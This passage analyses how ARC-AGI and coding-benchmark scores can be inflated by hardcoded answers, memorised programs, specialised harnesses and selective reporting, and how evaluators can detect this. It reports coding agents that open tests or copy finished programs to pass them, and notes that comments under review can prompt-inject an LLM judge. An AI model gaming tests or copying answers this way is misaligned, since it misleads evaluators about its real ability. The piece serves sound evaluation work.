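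Another difference is that *EvilGenie*'s judge could read a description of what the program should do. A reader who knows that a function should sort any list can see that a table of three sorted lists doesn't do that. ARC tasks never state their rules, so a judge has to solve the puzzle before it can tell `mark` from `corner`. If models hardcode mainly when they can't find the rule, the judge often won't be able to solve the puzzle either.

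Program length is a less likely explanation because ARC programs are usually short, like contest programs. *EvilGenie* suggests that contest programs are easier to judge than large codebases with complex goals, and Zhong and colleagues' detectors did worse on SWE-bench than on LiveCodeBench. METR's judge, working on more complex tasks, wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest attempts, compared with 1% for GPT-5 in *EvilGenie*.

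The published results can't separate the effects of borderline cases, weaker models and the missing rule. An experimenter could have one model judge the same ARC programs twice, first with only the demonstration pairs and then with a sentence stating the rule. If the model made far fewer errors the second time, the missing rule would be an important cause of the errors.

A judge that reads source code also sees comments and variable names, which may describe the program wrongly. *EvilGenie* notes that held-out tests are less vulnerable than judges to prompt injection, in which text under review acts as an instruction to the model. It suggests running these tests first so that the judge has fewer programs to read. With an ARC generator, an evaluator could run every program on fresh examples. The judge would then read only the programs that failed, to determine whether each one stores answers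 or applies a wrong or overly narrow rule.

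## Where does prior knowledge end and hardcoding begin?

Many solvers build their programs from a library of operations, and a developer who has studied the tasks can put knowledge about them into that library. In task 543a7ed5, for example, each pink rectangle gets a green border and its holes turn yellow. A developer who knows this task could add any of the following to a solver before a test:

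| What the developer adds | Where it helps |
|---|---|
| The output grid for the test input | That input only |
| A function that puts green borders around pink rectangles and fills their holes with yellow | Every input of this task |
| Functions that border any shape or fill any hole, in any colour | Some other tasks |
| A function that finds the separate shapes in a grid | Many ARC tasks |

Only the output grid is a hardcoded solution. The pink-rectangle function computes its output from a rule and solves every new example of the task. But the developer worked out that rule, and the solver only has to call the function.

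Suppose a solver contains one such function for each of the 400 public training tasks. It could solve all 400 by trying each function on the demonstration pairs, yet fail on almost every unseen task. Its score on the training tasks would be almost entirely inflated, even though none of its programs stores an answer.

### Chollet's argument

Chollet argues that skill at a task is evidence of intelligence only if we know how the system acquired it. Developers can give a system skill by building in their own knowledge of the task, or by training it on enough data to cover nearly every situation it might face.

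As an example of built-in knowledge, Chollet describes an engineer who solves an IQ test question and writes the solution as a program. The program answers correctly, but "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's". Chollet puts ANALOGY, a 1960s program for geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests, in the same category because its developer had already solved the general form of the puzzles.

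The example for training data is a table that pairs situations in a video game with good actions. In a new situation, the table returns the action stored for the most similar one. A table built from unlimited recorded play could master that game without being able to play any other.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. Apart from the averaging over tasks and training histories, the measure for one task is roughly

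skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are the information about the task that the system starts with, and experience is the information it gains in training. Generalisation difficulty is low if the system already had a way to handle the test situations or its developer already knew one. Stored answers increase the priors and reduce the difficulty, so a solver that relies on them can have perfect skill and still score close to zero on this measure.

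Nobody can calculate the measure exactly for a real solver, and Chollet concedes that quantifying prior knowledge in full is generally impractical. He instead recommends that benchmark designers list the knowledge their tasks assume and use test tasks that neither the system nor its developer has seen. For ARC, the list includes objects that persist and collide, goals, numbers up to about ten, and geometric ideas such as symmetry and containment. In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues still hold that it "should not be possible to prepare" for a task.

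### The case for hand-built operations

Chollet doesn't object to hand-written operations in themselves. In his 2019 paper, he suggests that an ARC solver could start from a DSL in which programmers have expressed Core Knowledge in an abstract, easily combined form. He thought that solving this part of the problem was critical to progress in general AI.

Competitors also have a practical reason to build a DSL. In *Initial Plan*, ironbar explains that without one, a solver has to write very long programs, which makes the search harder and uses more computation. ironbar recommends a "complete yet minimal" library and would extend it whenever the existing operations can't solve a task.

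Icecuber (Johan Sokrates Wind), who won the 2020 competition, chose operations in much the same way. According to *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2022), icecuber created the DSL by solving ARC tasks by hand. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) counts 42 functions in the DSL, with 142 variants in total. For example, `eraseColor` has a variant for each of the ten colours.

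icecuber's solver tries sequences of up to four functions. It applies each function to all of a task's input grids at once and stores the results, so that it can extend a sequence without starting again. Each function takes only one argument, which keeps the search small enough for brute force. With 142 variants, there are

142 + 142² + 142³ + 142⁴ ≈ 410 million

possible sequences. The choice of one sequence carries at most 29 bits of information, compared with about 332 bits in a random 10 by 10 grid. A sequence that reproduces several detailed output grids must therefore get most of that detail from the input or from the functions themselves. A function like `eraseColor` contains no part of any particular grid, so the detail has to come from the input.

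*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes such solvers as evidence that part of ARC is tractable and as a reminder that search can make up for weak learned knowledge. Supporters can also point out that developers can inspect each operation and, if a solver fails, see which operation is missing.

*Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025), by Joffe and Eliasmith, describes a library of operations designed to capture the assumptions people bring to ARC while remaining as general-purpose as possible. The simplest operations copy an object or change its colour. A solution consists of rules that each apply an operation to the objects that meet a condition.

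*The Price of an Explanation* (2026) uses a numerical threshold to decide which operations to add to its DSL. It began with two hand-designed libraries, neither of which could express enough of the public training tasks. A language model then listed one to three main concepts for each of the 1,000 tasks, and the paper added operations only for concepts that occurred in at least three tasks. The final library has 91 functions, about half of them for objects and the relations between them. The threshold excludes operations that serve a single task, but all the tasks used to design the library are public.

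Verantyx, a symbolic solver from 2026, is closer to the task-specific end of the scale. It searches through combinations of about 60 operations and uses no language model at test time. Its developer looked for geometric patterns in the tasks it had failed, wrote a function for each pattern, and checked that the solver still solved every earlier task it had solved. In less than 48 hours, its score on 1,000 public tasks rose from 20.1% to 22.2%. The developer reported that each new operation solved one to three tasks.

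Verantyx's developer defended it on the grounds that every operation has an explicit geometric meaning and that designing such a language takes real insight. That may be true, but the insight is the developer's, not the program's. In 2019, Chollet expected the variety of ARC tasks to make hand-written solutions a less practical shortcut, even on the public evaluation set, but Verantyx's score rose by 21 tasks in two days.

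### Would it help on an unseen task?

A rough way to tell prior knowledge from hardcoding is to ask whether a stored element would help on a task its author had not seen. A function that finds shapes easily passes this test, but an output grid fails it. The pink-rectangle function would pass only if another task used the same colours in the same way.

The best evidence of whether a library encodes prior knowledge or hardcoded solutions comes from freezing it and running the solver on hidden tasks. An evaluator can record which operations appear in the correct solutions, then remove them one at a time to see which solutions disappear. icecuber's library generalizes at least in part, because the solver solved 17% of the semi-private tasks, compared with 39% of the public ones. It isn't known which operations produced the semi-private solutions.

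Another 2020 solver has a similar record. Larchenko reports in *abstract_reasoning* that the hand-built part of a third-place entry solved 138 of the public training tasks and 96 of the public evaluation tasks. A contest notebook that Larchenko published using this solver solved five test tasks. The notebook may not use the solver's full library, so the drop could overstate how poorly the operations carry over to the test tasks.

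A developer without access to hidden tasks can set aside half of the public ones, write operations for the other half, and then test the library on the reserved half before looking at it. Verantyx's check that old solutions still worked can't replace this test, because a function that returns a stored grid would also pass that check.

The number of tasks each operation serves is also informative. Suppose, for simplicity, that every task needs one special operation. If n₁ operations in the library each serve exactly one of n tasks, the chance that the next task will need an operation outside the library is about

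n₁ / n.

This is the Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians also use to judge how many species a survey has missed. Here are two made-up libraries, each of which solves 100 tasks:

| Operations that serve one task | Other operations | Chance that a new task needs a new operation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10, serving four tasks each | about 60% |
| 10 | 18, serving five tasks each | about 10% |

Both would score 100% on the tasks their authors had studied. The estimate applies only if the new task comes from the same source as the old ones, so it would be too optimistic for a harder hidden set.

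The Verantyx developer listed three updates that together added eight operations and solved 11 more tasks. If each operation accounts for at least one of those tasks, at least five of the eight solved just one. Verantyx's whole library of about 60 operations solved 222 tasks, or nearly four per operation. Some decline is expected late in a project, since developers usually write the most widely useful operations first. The count of new tasks may also understate how widely an operation applies, because it leaves out tasks the solver could already solve another way.

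Description length is another measure, provided it counts the library as well as the program. A 600-byte function adds 600 bytes if only one task uses it, but 12 bytes per task if fifty do. *ARC-AGI-3* used a similar comparison to keep its games distinct. It treated two games as too similar if one program could play both and was at most half as long as two separate programs.

The working test must cover every contributor to the library, including language models. For the DSL in *The Price of an Explanation*, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the concepts and Claude Code helped write the operations. If either model was trained on a task, that task does not count as unseen, even if no person on the project had looked at it.

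### The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 harnesses

A harness can also contain knowledge about the test. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, its official leaderboard gave models no tools and only a short prompt, which told them that they were playing a game and should try to win.

The ARC Prize Foundation wanted to exclude two kinds of preparation for ARC-AGI-3. In what it calls task-specific overfitting, developers use knowledge of particular public games. In domain-specific overfitting, they prepare for the benchmark's games in general, for example by putting strategies into the prompt or training a model on imitation games. The foundation compares taking its official test to walking into a testing centre without any briefing. In its view, a specially built harness adds the intelligence of the people who designed it.

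The AI company Symbolica challenged this policy almost immediately by announcing a score of 36% on the public games. In its harness, one model directs others, which play the game and report back in short summaries. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a forum discussion of the result, lairv noted that the harness's developers said it wasn't specific to ARC. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at its prompts.

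In the same discussion of *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, falcor84 argued that no exclusion is necessary, because a harness that overfits will do badly on the hidden games. In *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 compared the policy to banning chain-of-thought, where a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, on ARC-AGI-1.

The foundation's account of chain-of-thought partly supports momom2. According to the foundation, the technique began as a harness around GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into its models. The foundation expects the best general ideas from other harnesses to be built into models too, and official scores would then reflect them.

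falcor84's argument works for task-specific overfitting. The replay software that scores 100% on the public games has no recorded moves for the hidden ones. But a hidden set doesn't penalise domain-specific preparation, which can raise the score on public and hidden games alike.

Reki's entry, which took second place in a mid-2026 round of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, is hard to classify. According to Faisal, it chooses exploratory clicks by fixed rules that favour small, button-like shapes in rare colours. These rules could well help on a game that Reki had never seen, so they pass the working test within ARC-AGI-3, but they would be of little use anywhere else. Whether they are acceptable depends on whether the score is meant to measure skill at this kind of game or the ability to cope with an unfamiliar kind.

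Hand-built strategies seem to have helped less than one might expect. Tufa Labs, which won the round, found that hand-crafted tools made its model play worse. The third-place entrant, Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, got the best result with all of the harness's extra features switched off. Murad also found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict the leaderboard score.

The foundation's main evidence against harnesses is the uneven performance of one from Duke University. That harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game new to the harness's designers but left it at 0% on another. It lets the model run Python code to search and transform its record of past moves. General tools often help on some tasks and not on others, so the failure on the second game doesn't show that the harness was fitted to particular games.

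OpenAI objected that the foundation's minimal setup was itself a harness and that its design affected the scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

OpenAI changed the harness to keep the model's reasoning and to summarise long conversations instead of truncating them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT, and neither contains any information about ARC. They pass the working test more clearly than Reki's click rules do, although OpenAI's comparison covered only public games. ARC Prize now reports results with providers' own context-management tools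 alongside those from its standard harness.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar case for a general-purpose harness run with Claude Opus 5. The score presumably comes from the public games, since outside developers can't run the semi-private ones. The model may therefore have trained on material about those public games, and the harness alone can't account for the result.

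Whether task-specific code counts as hardcoding also depends on who writes it and when. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in a harness that let it run its own programs. In a maze game called tu93, Astra wrote `maze_solver.py`, and later added `combat_solver.py` for fighting guards and `patrol_solver.py` for predicting where moving patrols would go. If a developer had studied tu93 and supplied these files in advance, they would be task-specific overfitting. Because Astra wrote them while playing, they are evidence of its own ability, unless it had learned about the game in training.

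### Programs recalled from training

A language model can also recall a whole program from its training data, such as `row[::-1]` for the mirror task, and neither reading nor running the program will show that it was recalled.

Karmakar, Prenner and colleagues (2022), in *Codex Hacks HackerRank*, looked for such recall in Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code that shares its name with the company's later coding agent. They used 115 Python exercises from HackerRank, a site for programming practice. Codex solved 111 on its first attempt. Karmakar and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the exercises:

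| Change to the exercise | Exercises tested | Programs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the input and output format | 100 | 84 |
| Keep only the first sentence, without the goal | 88 | 33 |
| Ask for something slightly different | 20 | 3 |

The 33 passes on prompts without a stated goal are hard to explain except by memorization. In one exercise, the only information left was that a Dr. John Wesley had a spreadsheet of student IDs, marks, classes and names. Codex still wrote a program that calculated the average mark, as the full exercise required.

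Codex failed on 17 of the 20 changed exercises and often returned a solution to the original. For example, it correctly wrote a program to add up the elements of a set, but returned the same program when the task was to multiply them. That program stores no answers, and the ability to add up a set is useful on many tasks, but Codex used a familiar program where it didn't fit.

Twenty variants are a small sample, and some of the failures may have been ordinary mistakes. Karmakar and colleagues therefore proposed using templates to generate up to 250 variants of an exercise. Software changes one or more details and compares each answer with a reference program. In an exercise on combining binary digits, Codex solved the original version, which used XOR, but failed when the operation was changed to NAND or XNOR.

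Codex was far weaker than the models of 2026, so its failure rate can't be used as an estimate of theirs. No one appears to have repeated the experiment directly on current models. The closest evidence for ARC is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour names unprompted, which doesn't show that it recalled any particular rule.

An evaluator could run a similar experiment on ARC by keeping a public task's inputs and changing its rule. If the mirror task were public, the evaluator could replace its outputs with top-to-bottom reflections, and a model that recalled `row[::-1]` would be wrong. A solver that runs its programs on the demonstration pairs would find the error and discard the program, a check that Codex didn't have. The experiment would be most useful for models that predict the output grid directly, since they have no program to run on the changed pairs.

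## How should a reported score be read?

Most people who see a benchmark score can't run the solver or test it on new tasks. They have a percentage and whatever the developer published with it. Six questions help them judge how much of the percentage could come from stored answers, selection or luck:

1. Which tasks produced the score? If the test answers are public, a program can store them all. A score on hidden tasks rules this out unless the tasks have leaked.
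2. Who ran the test? Developers who test their own system can repeat a disappointing run or leave it out. An outside tester can fix the conditions in advance.
3. Could the developers, or the model they used, have obtained the answers? Access to the test inputs may be enough, because people can solve most ARC tasks themselves.
4. Is the code open? Outsiders can then look for stored answers and run the solver on tasks of their own. If the code calls a commercial model, they still can't inspect the model's weights.
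5. What did the developers use to select the result? Choosing programs by their accuracy on the demonstration pairs is part of solving a task. Choosing the best of several complete runs uses the test score itself, so the reported figure will include some luck.
6. How many tasks were there? With 120 tasks, a score of 50% has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, and a score of 95% has one of 2.0.

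Choosing among a solver's candidate solutions to a task is different from choosing the best of several benchmark scores. Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes a system that writes up to 40 sets of English instructions for each task. Other copies of the model follow the instructions on the demonstration pairs, and the system keeps and revises the sets that work best, without using the test outputs. By contrast, Frieder's 87.22% is the best of several contest submissions, so it was chosen using scores on the hidden tasks.

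### ARC Prize's testing policy

The November 2026 version of ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes two leaderboards on which the foundation publishes scores. The foundation runs the tests for the Verified Leaderboard itself. Outside developers submit their own results to the Community Leaderboard, and the foundation reviews each submission lightly but normally doesn't check the score.

In late November, the Community Leaderboard had 22 entries. ARC Prize had run and verified five of them on semi-private tasks. The other 17 had scores on public tasks. One of these was ARC Prize's own "Human Intelligence Harness", which had as much human knowledge built in as possible and scored 95.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. A reader who looked only at the percentage might mistake it for one of the best AI systems on the list.

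For the Verified Leaderboard, the ARC Prize Foundation mainly tests widely used commercial models. A company must earn more than $10 million a month from its models, because the foundation expects commercial pressure to keep such models general. This is a weak safeguard against contamination, since Chollet and colleagues found signs of ARC data in the training of Gemini, which easily meets the requirement.

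On the first two versions of ARC, the foundation gives commercial models the task and asks for the output grid. The models have no tools and don't submit a program, so these scores can't come from hardcoded programs, but a model could have memorised grids in its weights.

ARC Prize runs each test once and marks missing outputs as wrong, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. A technical failure can therefore make a verified score too low.

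The foundation can select exceptional open-source systems on the Community Leaderboard for verification. Developers must publish the full solution and supply a notebook that runs in under 12 hours without manual help. The foundation first audits the code to check that the system follows the submission rules, doesn't log sensitive information and doesn't call unknown outside services. It then swaps in the semi-private tasks and runs the notebook. The policy doesn't list finding stored answers as a purpose of the audit, although a reviewer could notice them.

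The foundation investigates if it suspects that a submission targeted the evaluation sets or otherwise manipulated results. It can remove the score, publicly announce that it was invalid, and ban the developers from future testing, permanently if necessary.

The foundation accepts donations from AI companies but says donors get no access to hidden tasks and no influence over what it tests or publishes. Three outside academics review its methods, though not every result.

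The last condition for a submitted system is that its public and semi-private scores agree. The permitted gap depends on the version:

| Version | Tasks (public, semi-private) | Set expected to score higher | Largest accepted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400, 100 | Public | 10 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 120, 120 | Neither | 3 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25, 55 | Semi-private | 15 points |

In the 2024 comparison, the 10-point limit would have excluded icecuber (22 points) and MARA(BARC) + MIT (15.3 points). The limits apply whether the public or the semi-private score is higher. The rule can't detect much inflation in a low score. A system that scored 14% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 0% on the semi-private ones would be within that benchmark's limit, although the foundation expects semi-private scores to be higher.

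### Testing the three-point rule

On ARC-AGI-2, an honest system can easily miss the three-point limit through luck. Suppose its true score is p on both sets, so that it would solve a share p of an unlimited supply of such tasks. With 120 tasks in each set, the earlier formula for the standard error of the gap simplifies to

√[2p(1 − p)/120].

For p = 0.50, this is 0.065, or 6.5 points, more than twice the permitted gap of three points. Three points is 3.6 tasks, so a system fails if it solves at least four more tasks in one set than in the other. The table shows how often an honest system would fail.

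| True score | Standard error of the gap (points) | Honest systems rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.5 | about 65% |
| 80% | 5.2 | about 57% |
| 95% | 2.8 | about 30% |
| 99% | 1.3 | about 3% |

As with the 2024 scores, the calculation assumes independent tasks from a common pool, each either solved or not. If several tasks need the same skill, a system will tend to solve or fail them together, which makes large gaps more likely. Matching the sets makes large gaps less likely. For example, if each set contained exactly 60 tasks that a system always solves and 60 that it never solves, the gap would always be zero. ARC Prize matched the ARC-AGI-2 sets on human accuracy, which reduces the gaps to the extent that AI systems find the same tasks hard as humans do.

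Results for one Anthropic model suggest that gaps of this size occur. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model's semi-private scores at two reasoning settings and marks each public task as passed or failed. At the Max setting, Opus 5 passed about 95% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks and scored 90.4% on the semi-private ones. At the High setting, it passed about 91% and scored 88.3%. The gap is more than three points at Max and less than three at High.

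The limit applies to systems that outside developers submit, so Opus 5 didn't have to meet it. But it would be odd to conclude that the same model's score was inflated at one setting and not at the other. Luck or modest contamination could explain both gaps.

The rule also does a poor job of separating honest systems from inflated ones. Suppose a system's true score is 50%, but stored answers raise its public score to 60%. The rule would reject it about 89% of the time, compared with 65% for an honest system with the same true score. If every submitted system had a true score of 50% and one in ten were inflated by this amount, about 87% of the rejected systems would be honest.

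A looser limit would let through many inflated scores. To accept 95% of honest systems with a true score of 50%, the foundation would have to allow a gap of nearly 13 points. It would then accept about two thirds of the systems whose public scores were inflated by 10 points. To keep the three-point limit and reject only 5% of these honest systems, it would need more than 2,100 tasks in each set. At a true score of 95%, about 400 would be enough.

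The other two limits are easier to meet. On ARC-AGI-1, the standard error at a score of 50% is 5.6 points. If the public tasks were 5 points easier, about 19% of honest systems would exceed the 10-point limit. On ARC-AGI-3, the standard error could be as high as 12 points because there are so few games, though partial scores reduce it by an unknown amount.

Failing the three-point rule is a reason to look further, but it is weak evidence of cheating. Running the system again wouldn't show whether it cheated, because a task set that happens to suit the system would suit it again. The foundation could learn more by checking which public tasks the system solved and reading the programs it wrote for them.

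### Why a small gap isn't enough

A system can also satisfy the agreement rule when its scores on both sets are inflated. If its true score is 50% and memorised answers add 20 points on each set, it scores 70% on both and the gap is zero. The rule can detect answers that help only on the public set. The foundation also watches for a narrowing gap, which can be a sign of answers that help on the hidden set too.

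The two checks can conflict on the same result. The public tasks in ARC-AGI-1 are easier, so a system is expected to score higher on them. A system with equal scores passes the agreement rule, but the missing difference might be a sign of leakage.

A small gap between the public and hidden scores might also mean that the system solves nearly everything. Opus 5 passed about 99% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and scored 97.5% on the semi-private ones. Its public score could be at most 2.5 points higher than its semi-private score, however much contamination there has been. The gap is therefore no longer very informative about today's best models on ARC-AGI-1.

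Scores on the less exposed private set would help, but the contest is offline, which excludes commercial models that run only on their providers' servers.

### Two scores of about 95%

In February 2026, Imbue announced that its solver had scored 95.1% on ARC-AGI-2. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8%. These scores are almost the same but are supported by different evidence.

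Imbue tested its solver itself on the public evaluation tasks, whose answers anyone can download. It also submitted the solver for a semi-private test but learned that the foundation had put new community submissions on hold. The score was therefore unverified when Imbue published it, though that isn't evidence against it. The solver wasn't on the Community Leaderboard in late November.

Imbue published its code, the exact version used for each model, and the steps for repeating the run, which costs several hundred dollars. Anyone can check whether the solver contains stored answers, but not whether the public tasks were in the training data of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which writes the solver's programs.

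The selection within each task looks sound, because the solver ranks its programs without using the correct test outputs.

It is less clear how much the public evaluation set influenced the design. *Navigating ARC-AGI*, a community guide, advises developers to use that set once, as a final check, rather than to improve a solver. Imbue's instructions list an earlier version of the code for Gemini 3 Flash than for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Imbue says the framework and prompts were the same in all its runs. The code therefore changed between tests on the same tasks, but the change may have been unrelated to the results.

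Imbue's claim that its solver improves performance is better supported than its claim about the level of performance. Any answers Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised would probably have helped it with or without the solver, so contamination is a less likely explanation for the solver's 7-point gain than for the high scores themselves. The gain is about two standard errors if the two results are independent, and probably more because both come from the same tasks. Imbue's results with cheaper models also suggest that the solver helps. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 34.0% to 61.4%, and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, rose from 12.1% to 34.0%.

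ARC Prize measured GPT-6.2's 95.8% on the semi-private tasks, so published answers can't explain the score. The testing software is open, but the model isn't, and OpenAI's servers had already received the semi-private inputs when ARC Prize tested earlier OpenAI models. Readers have to trust that OpenAI kept its agreement not to retain those inputs. The score is still better evidence of ability on new tasks than Imbue's, because inflating it would require a leak, while the answers to Imbue's tasks can be downloaded.

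Neither score supports fine comparisons. GPT-6.2 leads GPT-6, which scored 95.0%, by one task out of 120, and leads Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 93.8%, by between two and three tasks.

The 91.25% that won the 2026 contest is lower than both but better protected against leakage. Yi-Chia Chen earned it on the private tasks with a system that runs offline, and Faisal reports that all the winning solutions are open source. For someone worried about stored answers, that makes it more convincing than 95.1% on the public set.

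### The latest scores on all three versions

Here are the foundation's scores for some leading models, with GPT-5.6 for comparison. The last column gives the results with the standard harness, which ARC Prize reported for GPT-6 and Faisal reported for the three newer models.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, main results table | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% (Astra) |
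| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% | 62.7% (Astra) |
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | 7.8% |

Ten entries in the foundation's ARC-AGI-1 table share the top score of 98.5%, so this version no longer distinguishes between the best models. That score also matches human results on the original private tasks, where Chollet and colleagues report that two people scored 97% and 98% and together solved every task.

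Zeng and colleagues explain that an ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number people needed on their first attempt. A score of 100% means the model finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The score is therefore not the share of games a model wins, and a model that completes a game after a lot of trial and error gets less than full credit.

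The foundation's main table doesn't show which harness produced each ARC-AGI-3 score, so readers have to look elsewhere to find out. This is even though the foundation's policy is to label results from the standard harness separately from those of the Provider Adapter, the harness that uses each company's own context-management tools.

The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. GPT-6.2 leads Fable 5.2 by 2.3 points in the main table, but with the standard harness, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 10.9.

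The choice of harness also affects the apparent rate of progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which TNW itself had published without the necessary caveat. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. With the standard harness for both, the improvement is 55 points instead of 92, which is still a very large gain in two months.

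Each of Astra's headline scores is also the best of six, one for each reasoning setting. Reporting the best score makes little difference with the Provider Adapter, where the six scores range from 96.7% to 99.9% and the best is 1.6 points above the average. With the standard harness, they range from 17.5% to 62.7%, so a reader needs to know the setting as well as the harness.

### Reading scores on coding benchmarks

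The same questions apply to coding benchmarks, but the reader also needs to know what the agent could read or change while it worked. An ARC model normally can't see the test outputs, whereas a coding agent may be able to open the tests, as in *EvilGenie*, or copy a finished version of the program it is supposed to write, as Salle and colleagues found. A copied program can pass every hidden test, so hidden tests alone may not be enough.

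An audit of the passing programs can correct such a score, but the corrected score depends on how the auditor counts copied answers. Suppose an agent passes 350 of 500 tasks, or 70%, and an audit finds that it copied the answer in 40 of the 350.

| Treatment of the 40 tasks | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 310 of 500 (62.0%) |
| Leave them out | 310 of 460 (67.4%) |
| Block the copying and rerun them; the agent solves 15 | 325 of 500 (65.0%) |

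Counting the copies as failures is appropriate if the score is meant to measure how often the agent does the work as asked. But it can understate the agent's programming ability, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the copies out assumes that the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the other 460, which is probably too generous if agents copy mainly when a task is hard. A rerun measures ability more directly, provided the agent can't find another way to copy.

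Some tests reject correct programs, as those in *EvilGenie*'s faulty problems did, and an audit that reads only the passing programs can miss these errors. If 20 of the agent's 150 failures were correct programs rejected by bad tests, the 65% in the last row would become 69%. That is close to the original 70%, but the original scoring would still have marked some tasks incorrectly. Developers who report an audited score should therefore publish the result for each task and the rule they used to change results.
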